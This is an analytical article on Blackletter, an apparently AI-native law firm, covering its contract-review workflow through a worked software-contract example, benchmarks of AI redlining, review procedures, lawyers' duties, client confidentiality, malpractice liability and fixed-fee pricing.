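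Some employment work doesn't fit either. Blackletter's ad for a US employment lawyer lists workplace investigations, layoffs and answering government agencies about discrimination charges. Even a simple separation can take weeks. US federal law gives a worker aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider giving up age-discrimination claims, so even if Blackletter drafts the agreement in an afternoon, the employer might wait three weeks for a signature.

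### BlackletterOS and client memory

Bipsiq's short description is the only public account of what BlackletterOS does. The software manages legal workflows, automates multi-step tasks, and keeps information about clients and their earlier matters. The lawyers remain responsible for the legal judgment, the advice and the outcome.

A workflow here is the series of steps from a request to a finished document, including who does each step and by when. An option grant, for example, is a task with several steps: drafting the board's approval, preparing an agreement for each employee and updating the company's ownership records. Memory means that a client who refused a clause in March shouldn't have to explain why again in June.

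A language model does not retain information about clients by itself. The usual solution, called retrieval-augmented generation, is to store past documents and notes, search them when a new request arrives, and give the relevant ones to the model along with the new document. John Sarihan, Crosby's other founder, told Sequoia Capital that he would want to load information about how the client's business works, the client's playbook, and an account of how the last negotiation with the same company went.

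Another solution is fine-tuning, or training the model further on a client's material. Sarihan is enthusiastic about this, but a lesson trained into a model is much harder to find and remove than a stored note, which a firm can correct in seconds. Blackletter has not disclosed which method it uses.

### A software contract, step by step

Suppose a startup called Larkspur sells staff-scheduling software. A hotel group called Calder wants a subscription for $60,000 a year and sends Larkspur its own 30-page contract. One clause makes Larkspur liable for all losses arising from the service, with no maximum. If the software failed on a holiday weekend and left Calder's hotels without staff, Larkspur could owe millions of dollars on a $60,000-a-year contract. This situation is common enough that General Legal uses a similar one to advertise itself in its Y Combinator launch notice.

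Blackletter has published only the outline of how it would handle this request. The rest of the example relies on what comparable firms and researchers do:

| Step | Documented for Blackletter | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Slack, email or portal, with an immediate fixed quote | Software identifies the document and assigns a lawyer |
| Conflict check | No public description | The firm searches its records for the other side |
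| Comparison | Lawyers write playbooks, and software keeps a record of past matters | Software retrieves past clauses and compares the draft with the playbook |
| Redline | The client receives completed work | Software proposes changes and a lawyer edits them |
| Decision | An experienced lawyer leads | Software passes uncertain points to a lawyer |
| Summary | The client receives one with the document | A language model drafts it and a lawyer corrects it |

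Larkspur's head of sales posts the contract in Slack and adds that she wants to sign by Friday. Moritz, which has a nearly identical process, asks clients to state their goal when they forward a contract. A lawyer who knows about the Friday deadline will contest fewer terms.

At Crosby, a system called Bailiff identifies each contract, sets its priority and sends it to a lawyer within seconds. The software may pick the lawyer with the most expertise, the one who saw the contract last time or the one who knows the client best, Daniels says in *AI-Native, Lawyer-Centered*, a 2026 Stanford Law School interview.

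Before advising Larkspur, the firm has to check whether it also represents Calder. If it does, it normally can't negotiate against Calder without informed consent from both companies, even if its work for Calder is unrelated. Software can search for Calder's name, but the contract might name a subsidiary such as "CH Operations LLC", and a person has to judge whether a match is a real conflict. The Rundown AI, a directory of AI tools, advises Crosby's clients to settle the conflicts process before sending any contracts and to agree on which of their companies the engagement covers.

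The conflict check could matter more for Blackletter than the firm's size suggests, because many of its clients are technology companies that may buy from one another. Ada, for example, could easily be the other party to another client's contract. Blackletter can still give a quote immediately, as long as nobody starts the work until the check is complete.

The software would next retrieve Larkspur's playbook and its earlier contracts. The search usually converts each clause into a list of numbers, so that clauses with similar meanings get similar numbers. It can find a liability clause even if Calder has put it under the heading "Remedies". But this method can miss small differences that matter to lawyers. Daniels gives the example of "reasonable" and "commercially reasonable", which get similar numbers but impose different obligations.

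The software therefore also has to compare the texts closely. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a method that splits a template into its key concepts and asks a language model whether the contract contains each one. The model can then check the contract's clauses against the template for anything extra. In Larkspur's case, the first check would show that the usual limit on liability is missing, and the second would show that Calder has added a promise to pay for all losses. A firm needs both checks because a contract can contain everything the client wants and still include a ruinous clause.

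A playbook adds the client's own preferences. Malik, Singh and Azad (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, built a system at Fujitsu that turns a playbook into rules a computer can apply. Suppose Larkspur's playbook limits its liability to 12 months of fees. The system would handle this guideline as follows:

1. A language model rewrites the guideline as a formal rule: flag the contract if it has no limit on liability, or if the limit is above 12 months of fees.
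2. The model turns the rule into true-or-false questions, such as "Does the contract limit the supplier's total liability?"
3. When Calder's draft arrives, the model answers each question and gives the passage that supports its answer.
4. An ordinary program applies the rule to the answers. Here the answer to the question about a limit is "false", so the program flags the contract.

The language model never decides whether the contract is acceptable. A lawyer who disagrees with a flag can see which answer caused it, and if Larkspur decides to accept 24 months, someone only has to change one rule. Malik and colleagues tested this method on five confidentiality agreements, using 95 guidelines from a company's playbook. Accuracy was 93%, up from 76% when they asked the same model directly for a verdict.

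For Larkspur, the comparison might produce this:

| Term | Calder's draft | Larkspur's playbook | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | No limit | 12 months of fees, or 24 if a lawyer approves | Propose a change |
| Payment | 60 days | 30 days preferred, 60 acceptable | Accept |
| Governing law | New York | New York or Delaware | Accept |
| Data breaches | Larkspur pays all costs | No rule | Ask a lawyer |

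The software now drafts the redline. It replaces Calder's sentence making Larkspur liable for all losses with "Supplier's total liability under this agreement will not exceed the fees payable in the twelve months before the claim." That would limit Larkspur's liability to $60,000. Lawyers usually exchange these edits as tracked changes in Microsoft Word, so Calder would see each deletion and insertion.

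The software can also draft a note to Calder explaining the change. Daniels says a thoughtful explanation makes the other side more likely to accept an edit, which saves rounds of negotiation. He finds AI very good at writing these explanations but weaker at the exact wording of the edits.

Some points should go to a lawyer regardless of how the software rates them. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes a system that retrieves similar past clauses, classifies the new one as acceptable or not, and suggests a revision. Experts still make the final decision on unusual cases and high-stakes clauses. An unlimited liability clause is easy to detect, but it should still go to a lawyer because the stakes are high.

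Larkspur's lawyer reads the proposed redline and expects Calder to refuse it. The software will hold personal data on thousands of hotel workers, and $60,000 would cover little of the cost of a breach. A refusal would also delay the deal by several days, and Larkspur wants to sign by Friday. The lawyer asks Larkspur how much data-breach insurance it has, and it says $1 million. She suggests a general limit of 24 months of fees ($120,000) and a separate limit of $500,000 for breaches. Larkspur has to decide whether to take that risk, because it would have to pay.

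Such departures from the playbook seem to be normal. Daniels told Stanford Law School that lawyers had weighed in on every one of the almost 30,000 deals Crosby had handled, and that in many of them the lawyers' judgment went against the firm's written rules. The admission is fairly credible because Crosby has tried hard to teach its software to make these decisions and would save money if it could.

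The lawyer should also record why she made the change. Otherwise, Larkspur's software might treat 24 months as the company's new standard position, even though she offered it only because of the data and the deadline. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed format for recording work that people and AI do together, includes a similar invented case. A partner at a law firm raises a liability limit from 12 to 24 months of fees because the client has a special rule that a junior lawyer missed. The record contains the old and new terms, the partner's reason and the rule.

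Finally, Larkspur gets the redline and a summary. The summary might explain that the contract was unsafe to sign because Larkspur could have owed an unlimited amount, that the lawyer has proposed limits of $120,000 and $500,000, that insurance should cover the larger one, and that Calder will have 60 days to pay. A language model can write this in seconds, but the lawyer still has to read it carefully because a busy founder may read nothing else. If the summary left out the $500,000, Larkspur could accept that risk without knowing it.

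### How lawyers improve the software

Besides writing templates and playbooks, Blackletter's lawyers help design the AI workflows. In its ad for a commercial lawyer in Toronto, the firm promises that the lawyer's expertise will make the platform "faster and smarter for the next matter", and it makes the same promise in its ad for a US employment lawyer.

Suppose two more hotel groups reject Larkspur's 12-month limit and accept 24 months with a separate limit for data breaches. A lawyer who notices this could add a rule to Larkspur's playbook to offer hotel groups those terms from the start. The software would then put the terms the lawyer had to work out for Calder in its first draft, which might save Larkspur a round of negotiation. If other clients that handle personal data had the same experience, the firm could put the separate limit in its general template.

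A rule that looks for the words "unlimited liability" would miss a clause requiring the supplier to "make the customer whole", which can have the same effect. Malik and colleagues therefore rewrite each rule to describe the harmful effect rather than the wording. They then test the rule by changing an acceptable passage so that it breaks the rule and checking that the system flags it.

Crosby works hard to learn from its lawyers. Three times a week, a group of lawyers, engineers and researchers discusses what went wrong in every review that took more than about two hours. The engineers also redline contracts themselves once a week. For the first year, the firm seated lawyers and engineers at alternating desks, and Daniels thinks sharing a room has helped a great deal. Blackletter's ads also promise close work with the technical team, but its US lawyers work remotely and its Toronto lawyer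 comes in three days a week. If Daniels is right, Blackletter will need another way for its engineers to see lawyers struggling with the software.

Lawyers also have to want to teach the system. Daniels admits that Crosby's lawyers came to feel they were working for the AI, because contracts kept arriving unless they marked themselves unavailable. Crosby changed the default so that lawyers ask for the next contract when they are ready.

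### Does each matter speed up the next?

The claim is most convincing for repeat work from one client. If Larkspur comes back with another hotel contract, the product, insurance and attitude to risk will be the same, so most of the work on Calder's contract will carry over.

Whether the claim holds across clients depends on how similar their contracts are. Stevenson told Asplund that everyone wants a contract "to be as unoriginal as possible", unlike an argument in a lawsuit. Daniels makes a similar point to Upstarts, which compares clauses to Lego blocks because the payment terms in a two-page agreement look much like those in a 50-page one. Work on one clause can therefore help with very different documents.

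Clients with identical clauses can want opposite things. A 12-month liability limit protects Larkspur when it sells software, but when it buys cloud hosting, it would prefer that its supplier's liability have no limit. A system that learned only that "Blackletter's clients want liability limits" would give harmful advice to half of them.

Lawyers also differ, and Daniels says they disagree more as they become more senior. Sarihan has suggested fitting the software to individual lawyers, since one person is at least consistent. A firm that wants a single playbook has to settle these disagreements first, which takes up the experienced lawyers' time that it is trying to save.

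The law varies most by location in employment work. In its ad, Blackletter mentions staff handbooks for several states and differences in whether states enforce restrictive covenants, such as promises not to work for a competitor. California and Ontario ban most of these promises, while Texas enforces reasonable ones, so a template clause that is enforceable for an employee in Dallas could be void for one in Toronto. Commercial contracts are easier to reuse across jurisdictions because the two companies can usually choose which law applies.

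Blackletter also has fewer similar documents to learn from than Crosby. If each of its roughly 75 clients sent four documents a month (a guess), the firm would handle 300. That would be about 18 of each kind if they were spread evenly over the 17 kinds of everyday document it lists, and fewer once the firm separates Canadian documents from American ones. Crosby was already handling 1,000 contracts every three weeks about a year after its launch. It concentrated on three kinds, so it would have seen nearly 500 of each a month.

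Even with plenty of repetition, the savings from a playbook shrink as it improves. Suppose a review takes 60 minutes, with 40 spent on routine checks and 20 on one difficult clause. A good playbook might cut the routine part to 10 minutes, which halves the total. After that, perfecting the playbook can save only another 10 minutes unless the software also gets better at the difficult clause. Daniels hopes for a larger reduction, from 30 minutes to between three and five for a lawyer's review.

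Crosby has the best data on whether this works, because every week it tracks how many minutes its lawyers spend on similar tasks. Daniels has described this measure in interviews but hasn't given the trend. The turnaround times he has given don't show continuing improvement. The median was just under an hour when Crosby was about a year old, and in 2026 he said the service took "two, three, four hours". These figures aren't directly comparable, since the later one is a loose description and the contracts may have become harder. But they give little support to a Crosby investor's claim to Upstarts that the next thousand contracts "will always be easier than the last".

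Blackletter has published no such figures. The most useful would be the minutes its lawyers spend on comparable contracts each month, counted separately for new and returning clients. If only the returning clients' contracts took less time as the months passed, the software would be making good use of what it had stored about those clients but improving little for anyone else.

### Why Rosenbluth keeps the tools in-house

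Stevenson's experience supports the reason Rosenbluth gave Riehl, that lawyers elsewhere are "disincentivized" from using such tools fully. Some of Spellbook's first customers were large law firms, whose software-buying committees cared a great deal about how big the press release would be. Stevenson says AI can cut the time for some tasks by 95%, which is unwelcome to a firm that bills by the hour.

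But Rosenbluth could have sold his software to companies' own legal departments, which gain when their lawyers work faster. They provide about 60% of Spellbook's revenue, and its sales to them are growing three times as fast as its sales to law firms. The disincentive therefore explains why Rosenbluth didn't want to sell to firms that bill by the hour, but not why he started a law firm.

A stronger reason is that Blackletter can tell its lawyers to explain their decisions. When a lawyer at another company changes a 12-month limit to 24, a software seller may see the edit but never learn about the insurance or the Friday deadline. Daniels adds a commercial reason for Crosby's similar choice. He puts the legal software market at about $30 billion and the legal services market at about $1 trillion, so a law firm can compete for far more money from its first day. The disadvantage is that Blackletter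 learns only from the clients its own lawyers have time to serve, while Spellbook already has about 4,000 customers.

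## Checking the AI's work and answering for mistakes

Blackletter promises better, faster and cheaper work than its competitors. In its Visible Hands listing, it claims that its lawyers and software "produce a quality of work legacy firms can't match". Rosenbluth told Riehl that the firm should eventually make top-tier legal services more abundant.

Blackletter has not published an error rate, and no outside audit of its work is publicly known. Under New York's Rule 7.1, a law firm can advertise a comparison with other firms' services only if it can support the comparison with facts. Blackletter may have such facts, but outsiders can't see them. To judge the firm's work, outsiders have to rely on tests of AI on similar contracts and on trials in which people did legal work with and without AI.

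### AI drafts contracts better than it reviews them

The test closest to Blackletter's everyday work is RedlineBench, which the AI-data company micro1 built with Crosby in 2026. Its three scenarios involve a startup selling AI-powered software to a much larger company. The two sides take turns editing the contract, four turns in all. A language model receives the contract as a Word file, its side's playbook and a description of the deal, and returns a redline. Lawyers had already done the same job and written down which changes mattered most. Three other language models vote on whether each redline meets the lawyers' criteria.

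| Model | Overall score | Score on the first redline | Average length of an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 30.3% | 510 characters |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.3% | 22.6% | 318 characters |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.1% | 21.9% | 518 characters |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.4% | 17.9% | 464 characters |

Every model did worst on the first redline, when it had to find the problems in a clean contract. The lawyers agreed most about what mattered at that stage, so differences in taste don't fully explain the low scores. Larkspur, the imaginary startup that received a hotel group's contract, needs this kind of review. The models also scored four to eight points lower when representing the startup than when representing its customer.

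The models also tended to accept changes they should have rejected. When the other side proposed changes, the models met 80% to 99% of the criteria that called for accepting one, but only 6% to 50% of those that called for rejecting one. If the hotel group deleted Larkspur's liability limit, the software would be more likely to accept the deletion than to reject a trivial change. The models' edits were three to five times as long as the lawyers', which averaged 101 characters. Long edits give the other side more to read and dispute.

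Micro1 gives no score for lawyers on the same criteria, so a model's score of 50% doesn't show how it compares with a lawyer. A competent lawyer would surely miss some of the points another lawyer thought important. Crosby sells contract review by lawyers, so it benefits from a finding that AI still needs them. All four models have successors, which would probably do better.

*XLaw-JP-27B* (October 2026) tests both reviewing and drafting. In the review test, an AI reads one clause from a Japanese model contract, lists the client's risks, suggests negotiation points and rewrites the clause. Claude Opus 5.5 then grades the answer against three to six points from the official commentary. The researchers' own model covered only 24% of those points, but it scored 83% when it wrote a whole contract from a list of agreed terms. It is far smaller than the leading models, so its low review score is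 weak evidence about them.

Other studies found a similar gap between drafting and reviewing. In a September 2025 comparison by LegalBenchmarks.ai, covered by LawNext (2025), lawyers produced reliable first drafts in 56.7% of cases across 30 contract tasks. The best AI tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in 73.3%, slightly more than the best individual lawyer. But earlier that year, lawyers beat the AI tools at redlining in a study by the testing company Vals AI, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. When a model drafts from instructions, it is given what the client wants, but a reviewer has to work out which of the other side's terms are worth disputing.

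Models also struggle with proofreading. *ContractScrub* tested them on the final check before signing, which looks for wrong references, misused definitions and inconsistent wording. Experienced lawyers wrote the test contracts by hand. Only one model found more than 60% of the errors on average.

### How often lawyers get contracts wrong

Blackletter can keep its promise without being perfect, as long as it makes fewer serious mistakes than the firms it competes with, whose work has plenty. Spellbook analysed more than 3,000 contracts that public companies had filed with the US securities regulator over two decades and found drafting issues in 60% of them (Carolino, 2026, *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors*). Most were minor, but Spellbook rated 2.5% as high-risk because they changed the meaning in a way that seriously hurt at least one party.

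Spellbook sells software that finds such errors, so it gains from a high count, but the pattern is still informative. The high-risk errors were mostly in terms about payment, liability and disputes, and they were much more common in note purchase agreements (15%) and in stock and asset agreements (12%). Younger companies made more errors, and more serious ones. Blackletter serves mostly young companies and handles their financings.

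AI now answers questions of legal knowledge very well. In a Stanford study, 16 law professors answered 40 questions about contract law and then graded answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey, 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*). Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat* reports that they also flagged the AI's answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often. But when Larkspur's lawyer offered the hotel group a $500,000 limit for data breaches, she had to know about the startup's insurance and its Friday deadline as well as contract law.

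### Trials of people working with AI

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial of AI in legal work. GPT-4 made the law students in the trial much faster but improved their work only slightly and unevenly.

A larger trial, first released in 2025, had better results. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave 127 law students six legal tasks to do without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that searches for sources before it answers. Work quality rose on four of the six tasks, by 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. AI also cut the time students took on five of the tasks by 12% to 37%.

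The only transactional task was drafting a confidentiality agreement, and neither tool improved the students' agreements. That is just one task, and both tools are now old, but it is the task most like Blackletter's work. The researchers also counted 11 facts or sources that the AI had invented in the o1-preview assignments and three in the Vincent AI ones, according to LawNext (2025).

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that participants reviewed debt-collection cases faster and more accurately with an AI tool built for the job. In these cases, the court may rule for the creditor because the debtor never responded. The tool highlighted the relevant passages and cited its sources. The researchers think theirs may be the first study to find large improvements in both speed and accuracy.

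Blackletter's software is purpose-built, so it is closer to that tool than to a general chatbot. But checking a court file against fixed requirements is easier to standardize than negotiating a contract. None of these trials tested experienced lawyers doing such negotiations, so Blackletter's claim to be better as well as faster is plausible but untested.

### Which mistakes to expect, and when they surface

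The best-known failure of AI in law is the invented court citation. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* lists consequences for lawyers, including fines in New York and Iowa and a temporary suspension in Colorado. Judges and opposing lawyers can look up a citation in minutes, so they usually catch these errors quickly. Blackletter does not advertise courtroom work, but its US employment lawyer's job includes answering government agencies about discrimination charges, and the firm could make the same mistake there.

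Errors in contracts are harder to notice:

| Mistake | Example | Who notices | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | A filing relies on a case that does not exist | The judge or the opposing lawyer | Days or weeks |
| Missed clause | Unlimited liability stays in the contract | The client after a loss, or a buyer's lawyers | Years later, or never |
| Wrong cross-reference | A liability limit points to the wrong section | The other side's lawyer, or both sides in a dispute | Days to years |
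| Unsuitable term | A two-year commitment for a startup that may run out of cash in one | The client, when it tries to leave | Months or years |

Suppose Larkspur's contract applies the $500,000 limit to "claims under section 9", which covers data security. A late edit adds a section, so data security becomes section 10 and section 9 covers customer support. Larkspur's maximum liability for a routine support failure rises from $120,000 to $500,000. Every sentence still reads well, so the mistake may go unnoticed until the hotel group makes a claim.

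*Better Call CLAUSE* (2026) tested whether AI can catch such changes by altering real contracts to produce more than 7,500 flawed versions. Leading models often missed the subtle errors, and had even more trouble explaining why an error mattered legally.

A client may discover a missed clause only if it has a dispute or tries to sell the company. In a sale, the acquirer's lawyers might demand a lower price because of a contract with unlimited liability. Without a dispute or an attempted sale, the client will think the work was good. Client satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of quality, particularly for a firm that has operated publicly only since June.

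### Why a reviewer may trust a fluent draft

Experienced lawyers often find a junior colleague's mistakes by looking for signs of confusion, such as a clumsy sentence or a term used two ways. A language model can write the wrong clause as smoothly as the right one, so the reviewer loses those signs. The reviewer also starts from the draft, which makes it easier to approve a sensible paragraph than to notice that another is missing.

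The best recent evidence on this is indirect. In 2026, four Minnesota law professors ran a randomized trial with about 100 law students. One group used Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarize five legal sources and produced summaries that were 50% to 70% better than the other group's, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Both groups then wrote a memo without AI, and the group that had used it earlier still did better.

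In the last stage, every student had 20 minutes to revise the memo with AI. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. The students who wrote the strong memos could presumably have rejected bad suggestions, but some apparently didn't. But the trial did not measure trust directly, and an experienced lawyer reviewing a familiar kind of contract might be more sceptical than a student with an unfamiliar problem.

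According to Midwest Frontier AI, the professors recommend that lawyers avoid using AI when they are tired or under an artificially tight deadline. Blackletter's 24-hour promise creates such a deadline every day. That should be harmless on a quiet day, but it becomes a risk in the end-of-quarter rush.

### Review procedures and their costs

Blackletter says an experienced lawyer leads each job, but it has not described how its lawyers check the software's work. The firm could combine several methods. The table shows estimates of the monthly hours each would take, based on the earlier guess of 300 documents a month and on guesses about the minutes per document.

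| Method | Lawyer's time | Hours a month | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every document in full | 45 minutes each | 225 | Slow, and tired readers miss things |
| Check the AI's statements against the contract | 15 minutes each | 75 | Misses what the AI left out |
| Have a second model look for errors | 10 minutes each to examine its warnings | 50 | May make the same mistakes as the first |
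| Read a random 5% in full | 45 minutes each | 11 | Does not protect the other 95% |

A full reading gives the most protection, but it would take up about one and a half full-time lawyers at a firm where at most seven people seem to do the legal work and write the software.

Checking against the source is faster. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) includes interviews with four lawyers about how they review a colleague's work. One compares each sentence of the answer with the matching part of the contract. That would catch an invented payment date, but not a clause the answer never mentions. Another lawyer therefore searches the contract for related keywords, then scrolls through the whole document to see whether the answer missed anything important.

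Software with a clause checklist can help with the second job, but it can wrongly report that a clause isn't there. *ContractEval* (2025) measured this error in 19 models across 41 kinds of legal risk. A reviewer should be especially careful with a "no clause found" answer, because it gives no passage to check.

A second model costs little to run. If each model finds 60% of the errors, 16% will get past both if they miss errors independently, but 40% will if they miss the same ones. RedlineBench is discouraging, since all four models, from three different companies, did poorly on the issues that lawyers most agreed about. A firm can make the second model more useful by giving it a different task, such as looking only for broken cross-references.

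The second model should also have a low threshold for warning the lawyer, because a missed error could cost the client hundreds of thousands of dollars and a false warning takes perhaps a minute to check. But if nearly every warning is false, lawyers will stop reading them carefully.

Sampling is the best way to find out how often the whole process fails. Suppose 2.5% of Blackletter's documents contained a high-risk error, the rate Spellbook found in public companies' contracts. A monthly sample of 15 would contain no such error about two thirds of the time, so one clean month would mean almost nothing. If the firm found no high-risk errors in a year's sample of 180 documents, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1.7%. At 3,600 documents a year, that would still allow for up to about 60 documents with such errors.

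The firm could also plant errors in some drafts and count how many its lawyers catch before the drafts go out. This would measure over-trust directly and require far fewer documents, because the firm already knows where the errors are.

Lawyers should review documents more closely when the stakes are higher. A lawyer might spend ten minutes on a standard confidentiality agreement but read every word of an investor's rights agreement. If the software decides which documents are standard, a lawyer should check a sample of those decisions too.

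### Lawyers' duties in New York and Ontario

A lawyer remains responsible for the advice no matter how much of it software wrote. The main duties are similar in both places:

| Duty | New York rule | Ontario rule | In Larkspur's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1.1 | 3.1-2 | Know that the software tends to accept the other side's changes |
| Supervision | 5.1 and 5.3 | 6.1-1 | Review its work before the client relies on it |
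| Confidentiality | 1.6 | 3.3-1 | Control who and what can read Larkspur's contracts |
| Communication and candour | 1.4 | 3.2-2 | Tell Larkspur about the risks and about any serious mistake |

AI complicates the duty of supervision more than any other. In 2012, the American Bar Association changed the title of its model Rule 5.3 from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance", and its comments on the rule cover services that use technology. In *Who supervises the system?*, Meyers and Adler (2026), executives at the large American law firm Akerman, argue that this isn't enough for software that chooses its own next steps. They think lawyers now have to supervise a chain of delegated decisions.

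This applies to BlackletterOS, which automates multi-step tasks. Suppose it classifies the hotel group's contract as low-risk and shows the lawyer only the payment terms. She could check every word on her screen and still miss the unlimited liability. To supervise the work properly, she would need to see how the software classified the contract and which clauses it left out.

Clients know that Blackletter uses AI because it advertises this. But a client who reads that "an experienced lawyer leads the work" would reasonably assume that a lawyer has read the contract. To be candid, the firm would have to tell clients if its lawyers read only a sample of the documents.

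Lawyers in both places must also tell a current client about a mistake that could seriously harm that client. A firm that samples its old work will find some of these mistakes and have to give clients unwelcome news, which is a bad reason to avoid looking. Clients benefit from the checks, since a wrong cross-reference is easy to correct before anyone relies on it.

### Keeping one client's information from another

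A firm whose software records past matters could accidentally leak one client's secrets to another. Suppose Larkspur moves to a different law firm, and a Blackletter client later wants to buy Larkspur's software. When the lawyer asks BlackletterOS for a negotiating position, it might retrieve the old file and suggest demanding a $500,000 limit for data breaches because Larkspur once accepted one under deadline pressure. The new client would gain an unfair advantage, and Larkspur might never find out.

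The usual protection is to label each stored document with the client's name and limit searches to files with the current client's label. The software has to apply this filter before the language model reads anything. If the model reads the wrong file first, a later filter may remove Larkspur's name but leave the $500,000. The firm can test the protection by putting a made-up phrase in one client's file and trying to retrieve it from another client's account.

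Labels can't protect information that engineers have trained into a shared model, because it is no longer a separate document. The American Bar Association's ethics committee advised lawyers in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) to get informed consent before entering a client's confidential information into an AI tool that learns from it. The committee considers a standard sentence in the engagement letter insufficient. The opinion doesn't bind New York or Ontario lawyers, but a firm that tells job applicants their expertise "educates our platform" should be able to explain clearly what its platform learns from clients.

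General templates are the hardest case because they are meant to carry lessons from one client to the next. New York's Rule 1.6 bars lawyers from using confidential information for someone else's advantage, but it does not ordinarily count a lawyer's legal knowledge as confidential. The lesson that software sellers should offer a separate limit for data breaches is probably legal knowledge, but the lesson that hotel software companies will accept $500,000 could be confidential if Larkspur is the only such company the firm has represented.

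### Who pays when the advice is wrong

Suppose Blackletter's lawyer overlooks the unlimited liability clause, Larkspur signs, and a data breach costs it $3 million. A $500,000 limit would have reduced Larkspur's loss by $2.5 million.

Larkspur could sue both the lawyer and the law firm for negligence. It would have to prove that the lawyer did not use ordinary skill and care, and an honest mistake doesn't automatically prove that. It would also have to prove that the mistake caused the loss, by showing that without it, either the hotel group would have accepted a limit or Larkspur would have refused to sign. This is often harder to prove, since nobody negotiated the limit at the time.

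In New York, a client generally has three years to sue from the date of the mistake, even if the client hasn't discovered it. The period can pause while the lawyer continues to work on the same matter. In Ontario, a client has two years from when they discovered the problem or should have, with a maximum of 15 years. If the breach happened four years after Larkspur signed, it might be too late to sue in New York but not in Ontario.

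Insurance would normally pay first. Ontario requires lawyers in private practice to carry it, with standard coverage of $1 million CAD per claim, while New York does not require any. With a $1 million USD policy, Larkspur's $2.5 million loss would leave $1.5 million for the firm and the lawyer to pay. Blackletter's $6 million might not be available to cover the remainder. If investors put the money into a separate software company, a judgment against the law firm would not automatically reach that company's funds.

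The law firm could try to recover its loss from the company that supplied the software. But software sellers usually limit their liability in the contract, often to a year's fees, as Larkspur tried to do with the hotel group, so most of the risk would stay with the lawyers and their insurer. The law firm can't pass it to the client either, at least in New York, where Rule 1.8(h) forbids lawyers from limiting their malpractice liability in advance.

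Lawyers' malpractice policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, whenever the mistake happened. If a startup law firm ran out of money and closed, its policy would end, and a client who discovered a mistake the next year could have no insurer or firm to collect from. Lawyers can buy extra coverage for the years after a firm closes. A client sending Blackletter an important contract could reasonably ask how much insurance the firm has, whether the policy excludes work done with AI, and who would pay for the extra coverage if the firm closed.

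## Setting fixed prices and covering costs

A law firm that sets its prices in advance takes on a risk that an hourly firm leaves with its clients. If a contract takes twice as long as expected, the firm pays for the extra hours, but it keeps the savings when the work goes faster. Blackletter therefore needs its software to save more on easy contracts than the firm loses on hard ones.

### Who gains when the work gets faster

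If a lawyer who charges $700 an hour uses AI to cut a contract review from four hours to two, her firm's fee falls from $2,800 to $1,400. A firm that had quoted a fixed $2,800 would still collect all of it.

The firm also has to pay the lawyer. If she costs $193 for every hour she works (a figure explained below), this is what the firm has left:

| How the firm charges | After four hours' work | After two hours' work |
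|---|---|---|
| $700 an hour | $2,027 | $1,013 |
| Fixed fee of $2,800 | $2,027 | $2,413 |
| Fixed fee of $1,300 | $527 | $913 |

Working faster costs the hourly firm about $1,000, while either fixed-fee firm gains nearly $400. Mathew Kerbis, who sells subscription-billing software to lawyers, made the same argument in a Stanford CodeX talk, *Mathew Kerbis* (2026). He said a firm with a set price can ask how to cut a ten-hour job to nine hours, five hours or ten minutes, because the client isn't paying for time.

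But the hourly firm that needs only two hours charges $1,400, just $100 more than the cheaper fixed-fee firm. A firm like Blackletter can charge half as much as its competitors only while they work slowly or keep the savings from working faster.

### Objections to the argument

Established firms quote fixed fees too. Torys, which like Blackletter has offices in Toronto and New York, offers startups "predictable fixed-fee pricing" in its *Startup legal playbook*. The *Exclusive Service Package for Start-Ups* from McDermott Will & Schulte, another large firm, includes flat fees for privacy policies and a fixed-fee schedule for trademark work, alongside hourly rates. ZwillGen's *Billing Philosophy* calls the hourly model "outdated," though the firm still offers hourly rates to clients who want them.

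A fixed fee also doesn't seem to be enough to make lawyers want AI. Lawhive, a British legal startup, first tried to sell automation software to small law firms. Its chief executive, Pierre Proner, told Fortune (2026) that many were reluctant to buy, partly because they feared that spending less time on a case would make their fees harder to justify. Many of these firms already charged fixed fees, so they could have kept the savings, but they apparently expected clients to learn that the work had become quicker and ask for a lower price.

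An established firm can also quote a fixed fee while still using recorded hours to decide its lawyers' bonuses and promotions. A lawyer who finishes a job early then has fewer hours to her credit. Blackletter could avoid this by rewarding its lawyers for something else. It offers equity and pay "commensurate with experience" in its job ads, but doesn't explain there how it will measure a lawyer's performance.

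Hourly firms can also raise their rates. To keep the full $2,800 for two hours' work, the firm would have to charge $1,400 an hour. Few startups would pay that for a routine contract, though clients may accept it for harder problems. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Enabled Firms’ Unbundled Offerings to Split the Legal Market* predicts that routine work will split off from work that requires judgment, and that some firms known for their judgment will be able to charge more for it.

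The simplest response is to fill the two free hours with another client's work. The firm then earns $2,800 from two clients in the time it used to spend on one, so AI has not reduced its revenue. Rosenbluth's disincentive is therefore strongest at firms that are short of work. Clio, which sells management software to law firms, projects that lawyers will bill 42% of their day in 2026, or about 3.4 hours out of eight, up from 39% in 2025 and 28% in 2016. The increase suggests that AI is not leaving hourly lawyers idle.

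A fixed fee also gives a firm a reason to do too little. A startup lawyer writing for AlleyWatch, a New York technology site, lists the idea that fixed fees "align" lawyers with their clients among the lies told to founders, noting that the work is unpredictable. When a job is larger than the quote assumed, the firm can protect its profit only by spending less time on it. If Larkspur's lawyer skipped the last half hour of reading the hotel group's contract, her firm would save $97, but Larkspur could lose millions if the unlimited liability clause was in the part she didn't read.

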